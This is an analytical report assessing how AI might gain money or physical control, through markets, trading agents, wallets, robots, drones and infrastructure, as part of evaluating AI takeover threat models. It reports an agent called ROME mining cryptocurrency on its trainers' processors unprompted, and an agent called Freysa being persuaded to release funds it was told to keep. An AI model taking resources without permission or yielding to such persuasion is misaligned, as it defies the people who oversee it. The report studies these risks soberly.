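American share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the inquiry by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

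At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If panic then doubled trading to 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though the extra trading might come from other people trying to get out. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of as many contracts, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

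The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they started selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers around, their programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price dropped another 1.7%. This trading raised the volume, the only number the fund company's program was following.

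At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when it resumed, and the price began to recover.

A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had shut off automatically, as designed, while staff checked whether the prices were real. Sell orders were filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

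CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", although MarketWatch's headline attributes the crash to one algorithm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, the official inquiry found that high-frequency trading had not caused the crash but might have worsened it. In 2015 American prosecutors also implicated Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a customised program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules, and none resembled the AI in the early scenarios.

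### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an abandoned function called Power Peg. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and they never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

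When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

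An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Knight did not want the router to make these trades, but the router was not an AI system, so the episode does not qualify this route for the grade of unsanctioned use.

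### A false tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes, losing $136.5 billion in value, according to Thomson Reuters market data cited in Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). Prices recovered once the story was known to be false.

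Nobody has publicly established how much of the selling came from programs that read headlines and how much from people. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) reports that more than 620,000 E-Mini contracts changed hands in three minutes, which suggests heavy automation, but it also quotes a broker who remembered ringing phones and shouting from other desks. According to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler thought the episode strengthened the case for looking at rules on automated trading.

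The hackers belonged to the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that stole passwords by sending deceptive emails. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes extortion and a hoax, but doesn't allege that anyone traded on the false news. If nobody did, the group moved U.S. stock prices without using a trading account or risking any money.

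Of the three cases, the tweet is the most relevant to AI, since any language model could have written it. It also did the least lasting damage, because the Associated Press could say that it was false. Of the other two, one ended when an exchange paused trading and the other when a firm stopped its own machine. Scenarios in which software wrecks an economy require a disruption that people couldn't halt or reverse within the hour, and these cases are no evidence of one. On this report's scale, the ability to disrupt a market has been available since at least 2010. No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a disruption of similar size.

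### Language models with trading accounts

Traders usually test a strategy on past prices, but that doesn't work for a language model trained in 2026, because its training data includes what happened to markets in March 2020. Researchers have therefore had to test these models on live markets.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. A 2026 Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor described a version in which eight leading models entered four contests, with $10,000 each per contest to trade American technology stocks for two weeks. One contest's instructions encouraged caution, and another's allowed heavy borrowing. Together the models lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. In the contest where models could see how rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and produced the best result of all, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418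 trades under the same instructions. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said the models mistime trades, choose the wrong sizes and trade too often.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios to trade at live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All 21 made money on American stocks, gaining between 1.8% and 6.3%. But they could only hold cash or buy shares, and the S&P 500 rose by about 5.3% over the same period, so only two clearly beat it. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession, only four of the 21 made money, and the worst lost 58%. A model's success in one market had almost no relation to its success in the other, and models that rank higher in general ability did no better.

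Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models were guessing by recalculating the results as if each decision had taken effect some days late. The delay made returns about 2% worse on Polymarket but made little difference on stocks. This is decent evidence that the models were responding to news, though sensible responses to news can still lose money.

Ten AI models began trading currencies, precious metals and a stock index in April 2026 in a University of Hong Kong test. Each had $100,000, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), but the school doesn't say whether the money was real. After six weeks Qwen led with a gain of 9.9%, while DeepSeek had lost 15.1%. (The school's announcement in one place gives first place to a different model, Kimi.) Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that more frequent trading did not reliably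 bring higher returns.

### Six months of agents and their owners' money

The largest record comes from a laboratory that built two trading systems and published their poor results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of agents between February and August 2026.

The first system ran for 21 days with real money. People funded 3,505 accounts with the cryptocurrency ether, set five sliders that controlled things like risk and trade size, and could add written instructions. An earlier paper by the same group, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), explains that only the agents could choose ordinary trades. They bought and sold 12 memecoins, joke currencies with no underlying business. Of the accounts, 16.2% made a profit, and the median account ended with 49% of what it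 started with. Owners still withdrew 92% of the ether deposited, which suggests that larger accounts lost a smaller share of their money or kept more of it out of the coins.

Fees explain some of the damage. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that traded its entire balance every time would lose half of it to fees after 30 trades:

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The accounts averaged about 86 transactions each, although most of these were presumably for less than the full balance.

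All the agents ran on the same model, and they often did the same thing at once. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. This is a small-scale version of the danger the SEC asked about in 2010, and it could become serious if agents running on a few popular models ever managed a large share of ordinary savings.

The second system, which opened in June, mostly used practice accounts at live prices, with a small amount of real money. By late July its agents had lost $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. They borrowed to trade at a median of five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets. At that ratio, a 20% fall wipes out the stake. About half of the positions that were ahead by at least 3% at some point within a day still closed at a loss. A fixed rule that closed each trade after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have lost less than the agents did. The practice accounts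 left out some real trading costs, so real results would probably have been worse.

Barton and colleagues compared these agents with human amateurs on the same exchange. Over one four-day period, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the humans'. This comparison is weaker than the agents' 353 trades make it seem, because four days is a very short time.

### Why a good fortnight proves little

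A common measure of trading skill is the Sharpe ratio, S, the average yearly return above that of a safe deposit, divided by how much returns vary from year to year. Over T years, the expected gain compared with the typical effect of luck is

S × √T.

Many professional fund managers would be pleased with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. In a two-week contest, such a manager's expected gain over a safe deposit would be about 0.2 times the typical effect of luck, because √(2/52) ≈ 0.2. The manager would do worse than the deposit in about 42% of contests, compared with 50% for someone with no skill and no costs. The manager's expected gain would take four years to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

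Counting trades is of limited help. Grok made 158 trades, and with that many, chance alone typically shifts the share of winners by four percentage points in either direction. Trades made on the same day also tend to succeed or fail together. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions in their second system as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too small. If the same were true of Grok, its 158 trades would provide about as much evidence as 25 independent ones.

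The group learned this partly from its own mistakes, retracting three earlier findings, two of which had identified supposedly profitable types of agent. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, and starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that nobody can repeat a live test, because the same market conditions won't recur, and that a model given the same information twice may trade quite differently each time.

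Luck also explains why every contest seems to produce a star. ThinkAdvisor cites a survey of 11 such contests, all of which had at least one profitable model, but only two of which had a profitable median. Suppose each of eight models has a 19% chance of making money, as in Alpha Arena, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81%.

The widespread losses are more informative than the rare successes because they can be traced to fees, borrowing and overtrading. They suggest that the models of 2025 and early 2026 could not be relied on to make money by themselves. The tests can't rule out a small advantage or show how much better the models of December 2026 would do.

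### Trading firms' own systems

Machine learning makes money in markets. XTX Markets, a London firm, trades about $250 billion a day using its own price forecasts. Its systems differ from a chatbot with a brokerage account in most important ways. The firm's staff train them on market data specifically to forecast prices, and limit how much they can lose. The systems also trade quickly and cheaply, and make so many small bets that a slight advantage produces a reliable profit.

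The Chinese fund High-Flyer came closest to fulfilling the early forecast. It used machine learning to trade, bought thousands of AI chips, and in 2023 founded DeepSeek, which became one of China's leading AI developers. Profits from trading software had helped pay for more powerful AI, but people owned those profits and decided how to spend them. A DeepSeek model later came last in the Hong Kong test.

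Language models also assist at such firms by reading news and drafting memos, while people approve the trades. Jim Moran, who surveyed the 11 contests, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its data and cheaper trading. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk said that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who finds such an advantage to keep it secret. Results from public contests may therefore understate what the best AI can do.

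### Wallets, bounties and gifts

An AI trading in 2006 would have needed an account in a person's name, because banks and brokers have to check who their customers are. Cryptocurrency, which began in 2009, removed that requirement for some purposes. A wallet is essentially a secret number that lets its holder spend the coins attached to it, and a program can generate one instantly. Converting large sums of cryptocurrency into dollars usually still requires an identified customer.

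In the spring of 2025 the conventional payment companies Visa and Mastercard also announced systems that let agents pay with their users' cards, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a method for software to pay other software for data or computing. Holding and spending money merits the grade "in use," judging by the thousands of funded trading accounts.

Some of the largest sums came from admirers. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose creator, Andy Ayrey, supervised its posts on Twitter. Someone then launched a memecoin inspired by those posts, and fans sent the chatbot enough coins that its holdings were worth millions of dollars on paper. Later that year, developers told an agent called Freysa never to release the money in its wallet and charged the public for each attempt to persuade it to do so. The 482nd attempt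 succeeded, and the winner received about $47,000.

AI has been slower to make money by selling services. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* opens with a fictional AI that earns its first millions by doing jobs on Mechanical Turk. In 2025, a group of agents in a public experiment called AI Village raised about $2,000 for charity, with suggestions from viewers. XBOW, whose AI system looks for security flaws, is a better commercial example. In mid-2025 the system topped the American rankings on HackerOne, where companies pay for such reports, although XBOW's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Its success suggests that agents will earn money most easily where customers can check the work quickly and don't much care who did it.

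Software could also make money by theft. In late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic had AI agents search 2,849 recently launched cryptocurrency programs for flaws, in a simulation where no real money could be stolen. The agents found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476. Newer models are much better at finding flaws, so the same search would probably be more profitable now.

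The clearest unsanctioned case is ROME, an agent that researchers connected with Alibaba were training. They reported that it had used their processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall detected the suspicious traffic. There is no public evidence that the agent earned or kept a significant sum.

An independent AI would also have to pay for its own computation. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading decisions, Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or about 49 cents per decision. A cheaper Qwen model cost two cents per decision, with no measurable difference in quality. An agent that used the more expensive model every 15 minutes, day and night, would spend about $47 a day. On a $10,000 account, it would have to earn nearly half a percent every day to cover that cost.

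Early writers were right that an AI could get money, but it has usually come from people who chose to provide it, such as the account owners above or Andon Labs, which gave its AI shopkeeper $100,000. AIs have had much more trouble turning that money into more. This hardly matters for small errands, since $20 was enough to hire the TaskRabbit worker. For dangerous errands, a lack of money may be less of an obstacle than the early writers assumed, because a DNA supplier that wants to verify a customer's identity won't accept a larger payment instead.

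## Controlling robots, vehicles and drones

The people most worried about AI made few predictions about robots, although robots might seem the obvious way for software to act on the physical world. A robot doesn't refuse a job, as a hired worker can, or ask who is ordering, as a DNA supplier can. Most of the predictions with dates came from companies that wanted to sell robots or driverless cars, and from a roboticist who thought those companies were exaggerating.

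### The home robot and the driverless car

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, thought that robotics resembled the computer industry of the mid-1970s, shortly before it took off. In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) pictured robotic devices becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". They would let people "manipulate objects in places where we are not physically present". This also describes how software can act through robots, although Gates expected people to give the orders.

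Gates gave no date of his own and wrote that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would reach critical mass. He did repeat other people's dates, including the South Korean information ministry's hope of putting a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. He was right that most robots would look nothing like people. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, says 55 million of the company's cleaning robots are in homes. But the Roomba vacuum cleaner was already on sale when Gates wrote, and the laundry-folding machine pictured in his article still isn't an ordinary household product.

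He thought robotics mainly lacked shared software, so every builder had to start from scratch. Free shared software became common within a few years, but the home robots still didn't appear. Robots also struggled to grasp objects of different sizes, textures and fragility, a problem he mentioned more briefly but which turned out to matter more.

Gates's best evidence of progress was two desert races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best driverless vehicle broke down after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished, and the winner averaged 19.1 miles an hour. Six vehicles finished a 2007 race through mock city streets, and Google soon hired some of the engineers for the project that became Waymo.

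Companies and their leaders then began predicting when driverless cars would arrive. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Nissan promised to sell them by 2020, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals, for taxi services, by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Brin came closest, since Waymo was giving rides to selected families around Phoenix in 2017, though with an employee behind the wheel. Nissan, Ford and Tesla missed their dates completely.

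### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he recalled that he was reacting to claims that truck driving and all other manual work would soon disappear. Most of his dates have the form "no earlier than". In mid-2026 he closed several of the predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

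| Event | No earlier than | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far off |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Arguably already here |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
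| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robots that carry parcels from a vehicle into a house, in regular use | 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |

This is a good record compared with the carmakers' promises, but such predictions are easy to get right, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks took more of a risk when he also gave a latest date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says that he was too optimistic and that the prediction is at serious risk of being wrong.

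Brooks also grades his own predictions. Waymo's customers in San Francisco can already order a driverless car to most addresses, which looks very much like the service he predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He doesn't mark that prediction as too pessimistic, arguing that the industry had promised cars that drive themselves and that Waymo's depend on people the passengers don't see. He agreed to count such cars for his 50-city prediction, but the looser definition didn't change the result.

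His point about hidden people is still a good one. Some Waymo staff answer passengers' calls, and others look at images from a car that needs help and instruct it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers earn around $20 each time they close a door that a passenger has left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals without trouble, but so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that the requests backed up and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo did not have enough people on duty.

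Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By late 2025 it had roughly 2,500 cars, and the Chinese company Baidu was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Vehicles are clearly in use on this report's scale. There has also been unsanctioned use, though only in the sense that applied to Fowler's eggs. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which the company had not intended, and it had to correct the software. Most people would call that a malfunction. There is no public case of an AI system taking over a vehicle or robot that it had not been given.

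### Unnecessary, or a safeguard

Yudkowsky paid little attention to robots because he expected an AI to have much faster molecular machines, and others thought it could pay people to do physical work. On these views, slow progress in robotics is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Sceptics concluded the opposite from the same slow progress, arguing that an AI that got rid of people would shut itself down. Its computers would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and very few robots could mend an overhead cable or replace a failed server. Some added that nobody could secretly build a robot army, because factories need permits and large workforces, and somebody would notice what they were making.

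Yudkowsky and the sceptics were mostly discussing different things. His answer depends on a technology that nobody has built, while theirs depends on how good robots are, which was changing quickly in late 2026.

### Why hands lagged behind language

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at perceiving and moving around. Language models later sharpened this contrast.

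Part of the reason is a lack of data. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written for other purposes, but hardly anybody records physical details such as how hard they grip a tomato. In April 2022 Google's researchers used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with fetching a rag. Other software had to move the arm, and that was the harder part, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The next year Google's researchers trained a model, RT-2, to produce the movements itself, as a series of numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. It learned from 130,000 demonstrations, which had taken 13 robots about 17 months to collect. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

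Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. People rely heavily on touch, while most robot training uses video. Friction shows why this matters. To lift an object of weight W by pinching it between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = W ÷ 2μ,

where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A glass weighing 5 newtons, or about half a kilogram, needs 5 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.1, it needs 25 newtons, which might break it. The wet and dry glass may look the same to a camera. A person feels the glass begin to slip and squeezes a little harder.

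Contact also makes simulated practice less useful, because simulators reproduce the shape of a room much better than what happens when two parts catch on each other. DeepMind's figures for an earlier robot model illustrate how much contact can matter. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line it up with the thread, whereas a bulb in its socket is already lined up.

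Rare failures are the other difficulty. A language model can produce a hundred wrong proofs and lose nothing but computing time. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving d miles without a death would be

e^(−d ÷ 80 million),

which falls to 5% only after about 240 million miles. A company would need at least that many miles without a death to show, by the usual statistical standard, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner.

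A single serious crash can also end a programme. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service, then closed it in December 2024.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose models began to control robots directly in the autumn of 2026. A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was impressive. Unlike earlier language models, Astra specified exactly where the gripper should go, but it paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that the model had "kind of shocked people" but wasn't very useful yet.

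Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the average success rate from 19.6% to 41.2% in tests by the robotics company XDOF, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The tests cover 16 jobs for a pair of real robot arms, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra could tie a knot in a rope. It could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

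Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the most detailed test of controlling a whole humanoid body, though it was done in simulation. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code they had written. They then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

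Success rates varied widely between tasks. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and every model could walk the robot to its goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

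None of the ten tasks involved repairing anything. The models were tested in new scenes, but each had already practised the same tasks and written itself instructions. The robot was simulated, so it couldn't wear out a joint or injure a bystander. The result is good evidence that a language model can learn to operate a robot body it hasn't used before from a few tries, but much weaker evidence that it could fix a pump in an unfamiliar basement.

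In *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese outlet, 新智元, described an October simulation in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. The model succeeded when told to hold the handles. All four general models in the test followed instructions better than a specialised robot model, but did worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

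By late November the general models had taken the lead in an index kept by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models by their odds of outscoring π0, a specialised model from 2024. The best model's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. On real robots, the top language model still finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing.

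Playground calculates that if the faster pace lasted another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend covers less than three months, and much of the rise came from two models released within eight days of each other, so there is little reason to prefer the higher figure. But even the lower figure would be a large change for the field, since the same index showed no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026.

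### Robots in factories and warehouses

Ordinary industrial robots are a much larger and older business. About 4.7 million were working in the world's factories at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025. Most of them repeat programmed movements or carry goods around buildings designed for them. They succeed because engineers have made their surroundings predictable. An AI that gained control of a welding arm could act only on objects within the arm's reach, because the arm is bolted to the floor.

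Google DeepMind wants robots to cope with more variety. In November 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It had already tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

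Those omissions make the 96% hard to interpret. If the figure is per bracket and the robot handled one a minute, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. A worker nearby could correct them, but then the factory would still need the worker. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model had needed only a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance on the real line. That is encouraging for manufacturers, but the robot was prepared for this particular job, and the trial didn't test how it would handle a broken bin or an unfamiliar factory.

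Brooks remains unconvinced by humanoids. In March 2025 he predicted that robots in real use would still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too unsafe to work close to people unless somebody invented new mechanisms. He has built humanoids since 1992, but he also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. In January 2026 he listed among humanoids' failings that they couldn't recharge themselves, although the Chinese company UBTech had shown one changing its own battery in July 2025. His point about safety has held up better. Factory robots have a button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall on somebody when its power goes off.

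### Military drones

Armed drones are the robots that kill people in large numbers, and most have a human pilot. The Predator, which the United States first used for missile strikes in 2001, had a remote crew that might be on another continent. The small explosive drones that Russia and Ukraine use by the million usually have a pilot a few kilometres away, watching video through goggles.

Radio jamming gave both armies a reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then follows its image and steers the drone, even if the signal fails. The software often steers for only the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though this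 is a wartime estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. She also reported that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly two million in total.

Weapons whose software chooses a target, rather than following one a person has chosen, have existed for decades in a narrow form. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. In the most cited case of a more general system, a United Nations panel on Libya reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had selected anyone by itself or that anyone had died, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

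American military policy leaves room for autonomous weapons. The directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to decide on every shot. Public sources support a grade of "in use" for automated guidance. There are suspicions and some plausible reports that machines have chosen human targets on their own, but no well-documented case.

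The harm done this way is already very large, and nearly all of it results from human orders. To use attack drones, an AI would need people or machines to build them, attach the explosives and carry them within range. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used 117 drones hidden in trucks, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator.

### Who would mend the power lines

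The argument that AI depends on people for repairs is correct for robots as of December 2026. Utilities use drones to inspect lines, and some use robots for particular jobs on live wires, but people set them up and deal with whatever goes wrong. There are also too few robots. By one industry estimate, manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, while the United States alone employs more than 100,000 people to install and repair power lines.

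How quickly an AI would suffer without them depends on the part that fails. Microsoft sealed several hundred servers in a steel tube and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. AI chips run hotter and fail more often. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 of them in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory caused about 200 interruptions in 54 days. Even if every one of those had been a permanent failure, the loss would come to about 8% of the chips a year, and after five years without repairs

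0.92⁵ ≈ 66%

of them would still work. Electricity is a more urgent need. Backup generators commonly have fuel for a day or two, and the Orkney servers drew their power from a grid that people maintained.

Robots that take instructions from a distant model are also vulnerable to losing contact with it. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so the same outage might cut off a robot sent to repair a power line. Waymo's cars had a mild version of this problem in San Francisco. A smaller model on the robot would help, but it would probably be less capable, and roboticists are still working out how to divide the work between the two models.

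So an AI that killed everyone in 2026 would probably not last long. This is a strong objection to predictions of a sudden takeover by an AI that has no molecular machines and wants to keep running, but a much weaker one to warnings about other dangers. An AI that caused a disaster by mistake would not have planned how to replace its own parts. One that gained power over people could keep paying the power-line crews to work, and they might notice no difference.

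The protection also lasts only as long as robots are clumsy, and companies are spending billions of dollars to make them more dexterous. Some people have therefore proposed preserving the protection by banning robots with human dexterity or requiring an on-site operator for every repair robot. A ban would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can see what a robot's hands can do but not whether it has a hidden wireless connection. But it would rule out the robots that Brooks thinks ageing countries badly need to care for the old.

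## Taking control of power, water and other infrastructure

Software can act on the physical world without a robot when computers already control the equipment. Power stations, waterworks and pipelines depend on operational technology, the computers that run machinery such as pumps, valves and generators. Hackers can sometimes reach these computers from another continent.

Few early commentators discussed this route. In 2014, one sceptic in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* wrote that the damage the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's nuclear programme was "far from taking useful control of important infrastructure". Since then, people have used computers to stop or break equipment many times, but there is no public case of anyone seizing a utility this way and running it for their own purposes.

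### Stopping a plant and running one

In a small town's water system, a pump lifts water from a well, a plant treats it, and more pumps push it up into a tower, whose height keeps the taps under pressure. A sensor measures the water level in the tower. A programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer, starts the pumps when the level falls and stops them when the tower is full. An operator watches on a screen and can change the settings, sometimes from home.

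Somebody who only wants to stop this system has to interfere with one essential part of it, whereas somebody who wants to run it has to keep every part working. Suppose an intruder controls 50 pieces of equipment and makes a serious mistake with each of them only once in a thousand hours. (The numbers are invented, and they treat the mistakes as independent.) A day amounts to 50 × 24 = 1,200 hours of equipment time, so the chance of getting through it without a serious mistake is

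0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 30%.

The plant's staff make mistakes too, but they are on site to correct them, take deliveries of chemicals and replace worn pumps. An intruder working remotely can't do those things, and the staff will be trying to get the intruder out of the system.

Wrecking equipment is harder than stopping it, because engineers expect controllers to fail and build in protection that works without them. Pressure vessels have relief valves, and many dangerous plants have separate safety computers used only to shut the plant down. In 2017 hackers reached the safety computers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They apparently made an error that caused the plant to shut down as designed, and investigators looking into the shutdown discovered the intrusion. The United States later blamed a Russian state research institute.

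### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In August 2012 the Washington think tank CSBA examined a growing fear among political and military leaders that an enemy could use computers to inflict "prompt, catastrophic levels of destruction". Two months later, in a speech in New York, US defense secretary Leon Panetta gave the fear its best-known name when he warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property and kill people. He said hackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities, or black out large parts of the country.

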